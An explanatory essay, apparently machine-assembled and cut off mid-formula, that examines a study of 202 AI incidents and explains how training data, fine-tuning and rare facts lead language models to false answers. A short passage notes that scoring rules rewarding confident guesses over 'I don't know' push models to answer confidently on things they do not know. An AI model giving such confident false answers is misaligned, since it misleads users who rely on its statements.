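# Where AI misinformation comes from: training data, failed correction and deliberate deepfakes

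## What counts as misinformation in an AI incident record

AI misinformation is false or misleading content that an AI system produces, or that people produce with the help of one. The term can cover very different events. In one case, a chatbot generated answers accusing a German journalist of serious crimes that the journalist had covered as a reporter on abuse and fraud trials. In another, Donald Trump reportedly used AI in August 2024 to fake an endorsement of his presidential campaign by the singer Taylor Swift. The fake endorsement was made deliberately and did not result from a malfunction.

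Both cases are in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) read 202 of its entries. They argue that when an AI system produces falsehoods, the problem often starts with developers choosing to train it on problematic data, and persists because those developers will not or cannot correct it. Yet they list the leading causes of misinformation in their incidents as people abusing AI tools, organisations deliberately using deepfakes, and public figures trying to sway opinion, and do not include training data.

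Both claims can be true, since the claim about training data explains why a chatbot's answer is false, while the claim about leading causes is about who is behind most of the false content that reaches a public record. Hadan and colleagues join the two with the words "In fact", which makes the second sound like a sharper version of the first, but it needs its own evidence.

### The terms

Misinformation, in the broad sense, is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is the part of it that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, hosts a classification developed at MIT that defines "misinformation" more narrowly, as falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. It puts deliberate campaigns under "malicious actors", along with cyberattacks and scams. Under that scheme, the accusation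 against the journalist is misinformation, but a faked endorsement is not. Because of this definition, a count of the misinformation entries there would include hardly any deliberate deception.

A developer is the organisation or person that builds an AI system, and a deployer is the one that puts it to use. Incident collections differ on who counts as a deployer. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, so a scammer with a voice generator is a deployer, as is a hospital with a diagnostic tool. The AIAAIC definition also includes the platform that hosts or carries the system, whereas Atherton and McGregor include a platform only if it ran the AI itself. Hadan and colleagues use "adopting entities" to mean companies and public bodies, and they put individual wrongdoers in a separate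 class of malicious end-users. Their list of leading causes counts abuse of AI tools and deepfakes by adopting entities as two causes, but an editor at the AI Incident Database could describe both as things that deployers did.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person or event falsely. Atherton and McGregor use the word only for deceptive depictions of real people, while Hadan and colleagues also apply it to a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. Satire is harder to classify. One incident in Hadan and colleagues' study is a video in which the activist Greta Thunberg appears to promote "vegan grenades". Its makers had labelled it as satire, but some viewers believed it, and Hadan and colleagues assign responsibility to the viewers who misread it. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out clearly labelled satire unless there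 is evidence that it deceived or harmed someone.

### From training text to an answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, develops its behaviour in stages, and falsehoods can enter at any stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through the model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next would have scored a little higher. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training reduces the quantity

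−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave low probability to what the text actually contained. Nothing in the expression refers to truth. A false sentence pulls on the model just as a true one does, and a falsehood that thousands of pages repeat will usually pull harder than a correction that appears once. Where the text has little on a subject, as it does for most private individuals, the model can still generate a fluent continuation. A plausible false answer that no source supports goes by the name of hallucination.

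A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not at answering questions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on judgements, by people or other models, about which of two answers is better. This stage shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how readily it admits ignorance. If the judges prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", the tuned model will tend to answer confidently, even on subjects it has learned almost nothing about.

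Once a model is in a product, its input contains more than the user's question. The developer or deployer usually writes standing instructions, which the software places before the user's text, and a badly or dishonestly worded instruction can skew every answer without any change to the model. The user's question may also contain a false premise. Many products use retrieval, in which the software searches the web or a store of documents and copies passages into the model's input. Those passages may be false, or the model may garble true ones in its answer.

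The accusation against the journalist could have arisen at more than one of these points. Court reports carrying the journalist's name may have been in the pretraining text, or a search may have fetched them when somebody asked about the name. Either way, the articles could have been accurate, and the system could have wrongly linked the byline to the crime. Hadan and colleagues attribute the case to the system's "misinterpretation" of the journalist's work, which is plausible but quite different from a developer choosing bad data.

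Generators of images, voices and video also learn from examples, typically captioned pictures or transcribed recordings, and produce new material on request. In a deliberate deepfake, the falsehood comes from the user's request. The generator may be working as its developer intended, which is why Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse of a system from failure of one.

### Who writes the records, and from what

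An incident record is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. The AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database both accept submissions from the public (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles a third collection by monitoring news media. An event almost has to be public to enter any of the three, and AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm.

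Submitters send documents, most often news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether each one describes a new event or one already on file. Several documents can support a single incident; the one for the fake Pentagon photograph has 17. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the AI system. The database's *About* page names only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, and anonymous submitters are second with a combined 156.

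The editors use rules to decide which falsehoods to include. They normally treat a chatbot's wrong answer as a product error and leave it out if nobody relied on it. They include an invented legal citation once a lawyer files it with a court, but not if someone catches it in a private draft. A fake video of a candidate counts as an incident if it circulates and prompts an official complaint. A misleading AI-made attack image does not qualify merely because it is political and offensive, since Atherton and McGregor also want a documented adverse consequence.

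These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but they make it a poor count of falsehoods, one that probably overrepresents deepfakes. A political deepfake is meant for an audience, so somebody is likely to notice it and write about it, whereas a chatbot's false answer is usually seen by one person, who may never learn that it was false. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular language model has millions of users, so even a small rate of hallucination can affect thousands of people. Editors can record these repeated errors as variants of an existing incident, or may never hear of them.

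Most entries are based on news reports because little else is public. Paeth and colleagues describe a collection built from media stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures, whose editors often cannot find out how the AI system worked. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base an entry on a court filing or an official investigation, but many events lead to neither. Legal reporting duties do not fill the gap, because those in the EU's AI Act cover only "serious" incidents and the reports go to public authorities.

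The records therefore depend largely on what journalists can find out. A reporter can often discover who posted a fake video and whom it hurt, but almost no reporter can learn which documents in a training set led to a false sentence, and sometimes the developer can't either. Even the people involved may stay unknown. On the AI Incident Database's *misinformation spreaders* page, the entry for the Pentagon photograph lists "Malicious actors" and "Information manipulation actors" as deployers and "Image generation technology developers" as developer, because nobody had their names. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use such categories rather than guess at a company from how an image looks. They also warn researchers that English-language reporting, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented, and that an entry records an allegation without judging whether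 it is true.

### Three meanings of "cause"

The AIAAIC fields that Hadan and colleagues list include developer, deployer, purpose, issues, harms and the "media trigger" that brought the matter to public notice, but none is for the cause. Readers have to work out the cause from the record's prose, and "cause" can mean at least three things.

The source of misinformation can mean the technical origin of an error, such as a false page in the training data, a round of fine-tuning that rewarded guessing, or a search result that the model garbled. It can also mean the person who acted, for instance by making and posting a fake video, or the party that could have prevented the harm and did not, such as a developer that ignored a complaint or a social media company with no rule against deepfakes. In the journalist's case, the technical source is uncertain, there may not have been anyone who acted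 with ill intent, and the developer is the most obvious party that could have prevented the harm. The faked endorsement involved no technical error. People made and published it, and the generator's developer and the platform might have stopped it or limited its spread.

Each meaning suggests a different remedy, such as cleaner data, penalties for the publisher or duties on the platform. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related point that measures aimed only at models could neglect harms that come from how people integrate and oversee those models.

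To test for causation, editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is a reasonable way to decide whether an event belongs in the database, but it does not settle which of the meanings above applies, and it cannot rank causes because several conditions can pass the test at once. For example, a fake endorsement might not exist without the image generator, and would not exist without the person who used it. Paeth and colleagues add that the question is counterfactual and sometimes cannot be answered.

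Later classifications sort the entries by cause. The MIT scheme has a field for whether a human or an AI was the main cause, and it counts "choosing poor training data" as a human cause. Because the field follows how a source presents the incident, a false answer could be labelled human-caused if the news story focused on the data, or AI-caused if it focused on the answer. MIT's *incident overview* describes a pipeline built on a language model that assigns the labels. The OECD's reporting form makes finer distinctions. The person filing it states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can mark intentional misuse or human error, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system separately.

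Hadan and colleagues recorded causes and responsible entities separately and allowed several of each per incident. But their list of causes mixes the three meanings. "Hallucination" is a technical source, "abuse of AI tools" is something a person did, and the "lack of AI policy" at media platforms is a failure to prevent. A single deepfake can get both of the last two labels, while a false answer may get only the first. They use the journalist's case as their example of the cause "AI misinterpretation" and list "AI algorithm" as the responsible entity. Neither label mentions training data or developers' decisions, although Hadan and colleagues blame both when they explain false answers.

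## The study of 202 incidents and what its counts support

Hadan and colleagues studied which types of AI incident are common and what contributes to them at each stage of a system's life. They discuss misinformation late in the paper, where they compare their results with earlier lists of AI risks. They did not design the study to measure misinformation, so anyone testing the claim has to use counts made for another purpose.

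### How they chose and coded the incidents

On 23 September 2024 Hadan and colleagues downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports with occurrence dates in 2023 or 2024. They kept the 210 that carried a label for "privacy" issues (126) or "ethical" ones (84) and removed 11 duplicates. Weekly checks up to 1 November added six more. Finally they dropped three that described an AI system without any verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. (Their text puts the total before that last step at 206, but the other figures make it 205.)

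An incident also had to be under official investigation or have raised significant public concern, and it had to meet the researchers' definition of a privacy or ethical incident. They defined privacy incidents using the 12 AI-specific risks listed by Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, and ethical incidents using 11 principles that an earlier review had found in public and private guidelines. False content could therefore enter the sample only if it also raised a privacy or ethical issue. A deepfake of a named person nearly always does, but a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election invades nobody's privacy, and whoever filed the report may well have labelled it as something other than a privacy or ethical incident.

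As a check, Hadan and colleagues read 20 random reports that had neither label and found that 12 also fitted their definitions. If that share holds for the 400 or so reports they left out, the study missed about 250 qualifying incidents, more than it analysed. Twenty is a small sample, but even a share of 40% would mean some 160 missed incidents. They acknowledge this gap as a limitation, but say the 12 showed the same patterns as the rest, which they took as a sign of saturation, the point where further cases stop yielding new themes. That reasonably supports their list of incident types but does little to support the proportions between them, because a sample can contain every type and still have far too many of one.

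Two researchers each coded the same 33 randomly chosen reports line by line, then met to compare codes. They coded the rest over five more weeks, working independently on the same batch each week and settling disagreements in a meeting. They give no figure for how often they disagreed. For each incident they recorded its type, its cause, the responsible entity, who disclosed it and what followed. They worked from the text of AIAAIC's own web pages, so their data include only causes that someone at AIAAIC had written down.

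Hadan and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it in September. It appeared the same year in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. The revised abstract keeps the 202 incidents and the main findings but has a softer tone, with "inadequate" governance frameworks now described as having "weaknesses". Neither abstract mentions misinformation or training data. The counts below come from the March version.

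| Code | What it describes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual imagery, impersonation or fake content | Type of incident | 78 |
| False, unexpected or disappointing AI behaviour | Type of incident | 20 |
| Public figures amplifying misleading AI content | Type of incident | 8 |
| Problematic database used for AI training | Type of incident | 1 |
| Abuse of AI tools | Cause | 54 |
| AI misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction or inefficiency | Cause | 21 |
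| Platforms' lack of AI policy | Cause | 12 |
| Swaying public opinion | Cause | 3 |
| AI developers and their partners | Responsible entity | 67 |
| Malicious humans | Responsible entity | 51 |
| AI algorithm | Responsible entity | 14 |

One incident can have several codes, so the rows overlap and cannot simply be added up. The counts are safer to use than the percentages printed beside them, some of which are wrong. Hadan and colleagues give 20 of 202 as 6% in their appendix, though the main text has the correct 10%. They give 22 incidents of poor business ethics as 3% in the text and, correctly, as 11% in the appendix. Another count, of 38 incidents, appears as 21% in one place and 14% in another, but the correct figure is 19%. These errors do not affect the claim about misinformation.

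A larger problem is that the codebook has no code for "misinformation". It lists 13 types of incident and 17 causes (one of them "no information"), and false content falls under several of them. The statement about the leading causes of misinformation must therefore depend on a grouping of codes that Hadan and colleagues do not specify. Their dataset and codebook are online, so other researchers could recode the incidents for misinformation alone.

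### Training data and failed correction

None of the 17 causes is training data. "Problematic database used for AI training" is a type of incident, and Hadan and colleagues found one example, a record about C4. C4 is a collection of web text that Google and Meta used to train language models, and it contained racist, pornographic and copyrighted material. According to the codebook, false and biased material got into the models this way, but it gives no example of a false answer that resulted. Hadan and colleagues entered "no information" for the cause of this incident.

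Two other codes come close to covering false statements caused by training data. "Potential AI bias", with seven incidents, covers discriminatory outcomes that may result from biased training data, flawed algorithms or a narrow range of perspectives among developers. Most of the examples involve facial recognition and predictive policing, and another is a chatbot that called Brexit a bad idea. "Programmed AI with problematic functions", with ten incidents, is the only cause the study assigns specifically to developers, and it includes workplace monitoring and apps that undress people in photographs. The study does not describe a false statement in either group that it traces to training data. It also gives no count to support its claim that false AI behaviour "often originates from developers' decisions to use problematic training data".

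The second half of the claim, that developers will not or cannot correct false output, has more support. Hadan and colleagues report five incidents in which developers tried to delete false information or correct a system's behaviour, but the problem later returned. They also report four in which developers refused to address false behaviour and withheld details of the system from government agencies. If these are nine separate incidents, and all belong to the 20 under false or unexpected behaviour, correction failed or never happened in almost half of that group. The true share may be lower, because people are more likely to report an error that nobody fixes.

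Not all nine concern misinformation in the ordinary sense. In one of the two refusals cited as examples, ChatGPT's developer allegedly would not correct inaccurate personal information. The other concerns Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters tool that allegedly made errors in flagging possible fraud. Such an error can do serious harm, but it is a faulty classification, closer to a wrong credit score than to a false story. The study's reference list dates the Fraud Detect case to December 2020, well before the period studied, perhaps because the dispute went on for years.

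Failure to correct a statement is also weak evidence of where it came from, because a wrongly linked name may be as hard for a developer to remove as a falsehood copied from the web. Even nine clear cases of failed correction would therefore not show that the errors began with bad data.

In the March text, Hadan and colleagues garble a figure that could have shown how far they blame developers for false behaviour. They write that algorithms are responsible for such incidents in "n = 12" and "n = 7" cases "respectively", without naming a second party for the second number. The second party is most likely developers, since the same passage discusses them. If so, algorithms were blamed more often than developers for these incidents, the same group for which the claim puts developers first.

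### The three leading causes

Abuse of AI tools, the first of the three leading causes, has the strongest support. Hadan and colleagues list it as a cause in 48 of the 78 incidents of fabricated or impersonating content and hold malicious people responsible in 44. How far these counts apply to misinformation depends on what the 78 incidents include.

Some of them are a poor fit for misinformation. Seven incidents combined fabricated images with harassment, and all seven targeted children. Students made fake nude pictures of classmates and school staff and passed them round. Such pictures can humiliate the victim even when the whole class knows they are fake. The codebook's example of the category is a travel agency that put an AI likeness of a professional model in an advertisement without her permission. The complaint there is about consent, whether or not customers were misled.

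Other incidents clearly count as misinformation. Hadan and colleagues count 31 in which deepfakes posed a risk to politics, the courts or the military. These include a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, to which they attribute a 0.26% fall in the US stock market, and a fake video in which the president of the Philippines seemed to order an attack on China. Frauds would add to the number, such as one in which a fake version of the YouTube personality MrBeast offered viewers iPhones and another in which scammers used the faces of British television doctors to sell health products.

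The number of fabricated-content incidents that amount to misinformation is therefore between 31 and 78. The codes for consequences narrow this range only a little. Of the 78 incidents, 44 harmed a single person and 28 led to "public and group harms, false beliefs". But the second code is very broad. The codebook's example is Amazon employees watching customers' private home videos, which involved no false beliefs.

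Even the low figure of 31 exceeds the 20 incidents of false or unexpected AI behaviour, some of which are not statements. So deliberate fabrication is probably the most common source of misinformation in this sample, although Hadan and colleagues do not say how many of the 31 they attribute to abuse.

Hadan and colleagues give no count for the second leading cause, deliberate use of deepfakes by organisations, but their other counts allow a rough minimum for the incidents that could include it. Among the 78 incidents, they hold malicious people responsible in 44, developers in 11 and a user who misread satire in one. Even if none of these overlap, 22 incidents remain in which they must have named some other party or nobody. Some of the 22 will involve organisations that used deepfakes, like the travel agency. Others may involve platforms that did not intentionally use a deepfake but failed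 to take down somebody else's, because the study counts an organisation as an adopter even if it only lets its users use AI.

The third leading cause, public figures trying to sway opinion, has the weakest support in the counts. "Swaying public opinion" is a cause in three incidents, all involving political deepfakes, and in the results section Hadan and colleagues attribute them to government authorities, not to public figures in general. Eight incidents involve public figures who amplified misleading AI content, but that type is defined to include people who did so by mistake. When discussing responsibility, Hadan and colleagues link public figures to five of the eight incidents and to a deliberate attempt to sway opinion in two.

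By comparison, Hadan and colleagues give AI misinterpretation, hallucination, malfunction or inefficiency as a cause in 21 incidents. Some of those are wrong face matches or false accusations of plagiarism, which a recount limited to misinformation would leave out. But unless the recount left out nearly all 21, AI error would still rank above public figures as a cause. Going by their figures, the first item on the list is sound, the second has no published number and the third is probably in the wrong place. The list could instead rank causes by importance, since a political deepfake can matter far more than its share of a count, but Hadan and colleagues don't measure importance.

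### The contrast with the MIT AI Risk Repository

Hadan and colleagues present their finding as a correction to previous studies, which they say "attributed misinformation to AI's false behavior". For this claim they cite the MIT AI Risk Repository, the source of the classification that the AI Incident Database hosts. The current edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 published taxonomies and frameworks. Slattery and colleagues code each description that gives enough detail for who causes the risk (a human, an AI or "other"), whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

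They also sort the risks by domain, putting accidental falsehoods under misinformation and deliberate deception under malicious actors and misuse. The malicious actors domain has separate categories for disinformation campaigns and "humiliating or sexual imagery". If Hadan and colleagues had used this scheme, most of the 78 fabricated-content incidents would have fallen under malicious actors and very few under misinformation.

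An earlier edition of the repository listed AI as the cause in 87% of its entries on false or misleading information, and humans as the cause in 72% of those on disinformation, surveillance and influence. The MIT group had thus already attributed deliberate deception mainly to people. The contrast that Hadan and colleagues draw comes from comparing the MIT figure for accidental falsehoods with their own findings for accidental and deliberate falsehoods combined.

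A small calculation gives an idea of how much the merging matters. Let w be the share of deliberate fabrications in a merged category, and h the share of accidental falsehoods that humans cause. With the MIT figure of 72% for deliberate cases, the human-caused share of the whole is

H = 0.72w + h(1 − w),

where h can be at most 0.13, since AI accounts for the other 87%. Hadan and colleagues have 78 incidents of fabricated content and 20 of false or unexpected behaviour, which makes w about 0.80 if the two groups do not overlap. H then comes to between 57% and 60%, so people are the leading cause of "misinformation" on MIT's own rates. With the mix reversed, 20 fabrications to 78 false answers, H falls to between 15% and 25%, and AI leads by a wide margin. The match between the two sets of categories is loose, and the 78 include sexual images that MIT files elsewhere. Still, a change in the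 mix is enough to reverse the answer while the explanation of each kind of falsehood stays the same.

The two sources mostly agree when each kind of incident is considered separately. Hadan and colleagues list human abuse of AI tools as a cause in 48 of 78 fabricated-content incidents (62%), while MIT's figure for human causes is 72%. For false or unexpected AI behaviour, the most common cause in Hadan and colleagues' data is AI misinterpretation, hallucination or malfunction, which is close to what MIT means by an AI cause.

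The percentages also measure different things. The MIT entries are risks described in documents, so 87% is the share of those descriptions that present AI as the cause. A risk that many frameworks repeat will have many entries, even if it has never happened. Slattery and colleagues say their causal scheme describes how existing taxonomies attribute risk. The AI Incident Database, where editors apply the MIT domains to real events, lists more incidents under malicious actors and misuse (283) than under misinformation (109), though the first group also includes cyberattacks and other misuse unrelated to false content.

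One disagreement remains after the categories are separated, and Hadan and colleagues have a point. Saying that an AI caused a false answer leaves out the people who chose its data, tuned it and sold it. Slattery and colleagues accept that their scheme simplifies, since many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They put 21% of the coded risks under "other" because the cause was ambiguous or was a combination of the two. They add that the taxonomies they drew on seldom develop the idea of a combined cause.

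### What public records can show about developers

Hadan and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used two years of reports from a single repository, and could include only incidents that had become public. They relied on the reports being clear and truthful, so any factor a report left out is missing from their data too. They also say that their backgrounds, in fields such as deceptive design and computer privacy, may have influenced how they interpreted the reports, and they invite researchers from other disciplines to repeat the work.

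Hadan and colleagues write that they "cannot fully untangle the internal decision-making processes" behind incidents that involve developers and deployers. Of the study's limits, this one bears most directly on training data, because choosing a training set is an internal decision. AI developers disclosed six of the 202 incidents and adopting entities four, while victims and the general public disclosed 76, which suggests how little information about these decisions gets out.

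This limit weakens the claim, but it also means that one training-data incident in 202 doesn't show that bad data rarely matter. Reporters can't see most training sets, so a false answer that began with a bad web page would normally reach AIAAIC with no record of that source. Hadan and colleagues would have found about the same number whether bad data cause very few false answers or most of them.

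Hadan and colleagues' reading is strongest as a claim about responsibility, which their title also asks about. A developer that trains a model on web text it has not checked, sells access to the model and then cannot remove a false accusation against a named person bears considerable responsibility, even if nobody ever finds the page behind the accusation. The same reasoning extends to deepfakes, since Hadan and colleagues hold developers partly responsible when a service encourages users to make fakes of real people. The failed and refused corrections are their best evidence for this claim about responsibility. The claim that false answers *often* begin with problematic data is about frequency, and it needs evidence from models whose training text researchers can control or search.

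## How training data leads a language model to false answers

Researchers who train a model themselves can count how often its training text contains a fact, or change the text and see which answers change. These studies and a 2025 mathematical theory of error show that bad data cause some false answers, and that others would remain even if every training document were accurate.

To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Those probabilities tend to follow the proportions in the training text. Suppose that a share q of the training passages that reach some point continue with one answer, and the rest with another. If the model gives the first answer probability p, its average loss at that point is

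−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. So if 70% of the passages about whether people use only a tenth of their brains repeat the myth, training pushes the model towards repeating it 70% of the time. Software that always picks the likeliest continuation would then produce the myth every time.

In a real model, few training passages occur more than once, and all of them share the same internal numbers. This sharing lets the model answer questions in wording that its training text never contained, but it also means the model can learn the form of a statement without the content. For example, thousands of sentences beginning "She was born on" make a date the likely continuation, even if none of them was about the woman in the question.

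### Copied falsehoods, old facts and fiction

A model that repeats a popular myth has learned its training text correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) class such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that large training corpora often contain many factual errors. The best-known test for repeated myths is TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if larger models reproduced their training text more faithfully.

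Fine-tuning has since reduced this kind of error. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 60% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which is harder to compare with the earlier results, and that most of the gain over its previous model came from fine-tuning. Scores on that version now mean little, because the questions and answers have been public for years and have probably entered training data. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja also showed that applying simple rules to the answer options, without using the question, could score 79.6%.

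Training documents can also mislead a model when they were correct at the time of writing but have since gone out of date. Just after an election, for example, years of accurate news stories name the old president and few name the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 8,746 cases in which a post, such as head of state, chief executive or coach, changed hands. It used four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), none of them fine-tuned for chat. When asked who holds the post, each model gave the former holder a higher probability than the newer one in 53–54% of cases.

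In some of these cases the model had stored the newer name. Hossain and colleagues kept only the records in which a model gave that name a reasonable probability once the question contained a date ("As of 2023, who was ..."). Among those, 4% to 10% showed a clear conflict, in which the model preferred the old name on the plain question but the new one on the dated question. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts. By a calculation from their figures, these conflicts make up at most about an eighth of all the outdated preferences they found. In most of the others the newer fact was probably weak or missing. They suspect that models favor older facts because those facts appeared more often during training, but they tested this only indirectly.

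A model can also answer a question about the present correctly but get the answer's date wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models on such questions, first on the answer alone and then on the answer and its date together. Requiring the right date lowered scores on Wikipedia-based questions by 21.7% on average.

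Jokes and fiction contain many sentences that are false about the real world but fit the text around them. The surrounding text often shows the genre, and a model can learn to associate dragons with castles and quests. The risk is greatest when untrue text looks like reliable prose, as in a deadpan news parody identified only by the website's name, which may be lost when software extracts the text from the page. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the general point in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the data most likely to harm a model are falsehoods it cannot distinguish from high-quality text. The experiments below do not separate satire from other untrue text, so it is hard to say how many false answers start as jokes.

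### Why accurate text still leaves errors

The remaining source of false answers is facts that appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn. Kalai and colleagues have a theory of these errors. Its main assumption, that the training text contains no errors, favors developers.

They divide a set of plausible strings of text into valid strings, V, and errors, E. Training text comes from a probability distribution, p, which assigns zero probability to every error. Training on samples of that text produces a model with its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E, which is the chance that a string the model generates is false.

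Kalai and colleagues compare generation with an easier-looking task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the strings in this task come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The task is to label each string as valid or not. Any language model can do this: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise label it an error. Let err_iiv be the share of strings that this procedure gets wrong. Then

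err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to A and A's probability in the training distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv equals the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of all errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors above it cannot exceed the total probability the model gives to those errors. The share of training text below the threshold differs by at most δ from the probability that the model's own output falls there. That output consists of errors and at most |V| valid strings, and each valid string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so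 together the valid strings contribute at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the bound rearranged.

Kalai and colleagues also show why δ should be small after pretraining. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all strings above the threshold up or down together, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

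Birthdays make a good example because nothing else about a person predicts them. Suppose that someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and that the text always answers questions of this kind with a date. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, and the two valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". The best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure labels every date an error and misjudges the entire valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv one half. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the true error rate of such guessing is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

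Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

A real corpus mixes obscure people with famous ones. To cover the mixture, Kalai and colleagues count the questions that the training data answer exactly once. If S is the set of those questions and N the number of training examples, the singleton rate is

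sr = |S|/N.

The singleton rate is the share of examples, not people, that are about someone who appears only once. Suppose the training data has ten statements of birthdays, six for Einstein, two for Turing and one each for two other people. Half of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

The rate matters because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something not seen at all. In the theory, the facts that appear once in the training data therefore indicate how many questions will concern facts missing from it. The theory does not claim that models fail on the facts that appear once, which a model may well memorise.

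For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum is over all questions. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of them about people who appear once. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364 or 0.0055, and the third is about 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) therefore gives a false date at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep the error down to about 20.1% on these numbers, so there is little slack. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error falls to 7.7%. The theorem says most about very large collections.

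The result covers only facts with no pattern behind them, but a model can often infer a person's likely nationality or profession from other information. The result also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would get more errors than the formula gives.

The theory allows for a finished product that avoids false answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and the formula permits this because such a model would be badly calibrated, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, those fresh from pretraining. They blame much of what remains after fine-tuning on scoring rules that reward guessing.

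Theorists have also studied whether ruling out errors limits what an algorithm can generate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses an abstract setting in which an algorithm sees more and more examples of an unknown language and must keep producing new strings from it. Algorithms allowed to keep making mistakes forever, even at a rate that shrinks to zero, can handle some collections of languages that no algorithm limited to a finite number of mistakes can. This result concerns formal languages, not facts about the world, so it doesn't provide an error rate for chatbots.

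### What "problematic data" explains

Hadan and colleagues claim that false output often begins with a choice of problematic data. This fits copied falsehoods well, because someone could have left out the page that contained them. It also fits fiction repeated as fact, if the developer kept a parody but lost the label marking it as one. The claim fits outdated facts less well, since each document may have been accurate when it was written, and the fault lies in the age of the collection or in missing dates.

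Cleaning the training data does not stop a model from inventing answers about rare facts, such as a little-known person's birthday. The data mentions these facts too few times for the model to learn them, and deleting pages can only reduce the number of mentions. A developer may still be responsible for selling a system that invents birthdays.

### Experiments on frequency and size

For *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight small models of four designs on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They counted how many sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, and checked whether each model gave the true statement a higher probability than false alternatives. The models were right 79% to 89% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on facts with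 fewer.

Models trained only on Wikipedia, which has errors but which few people would call a problematic source, still got more than two-thirds of the less frequent facts wrong. The models had 170 to 430 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and the test didn't let them decline to answer. The count of how often each fact appears is also crude, because a sentence can name an aircraft and a company without saying that the company built the aircraft.

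To describe the effect of repetition, Christoph and colleagues fitted the curve

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α),

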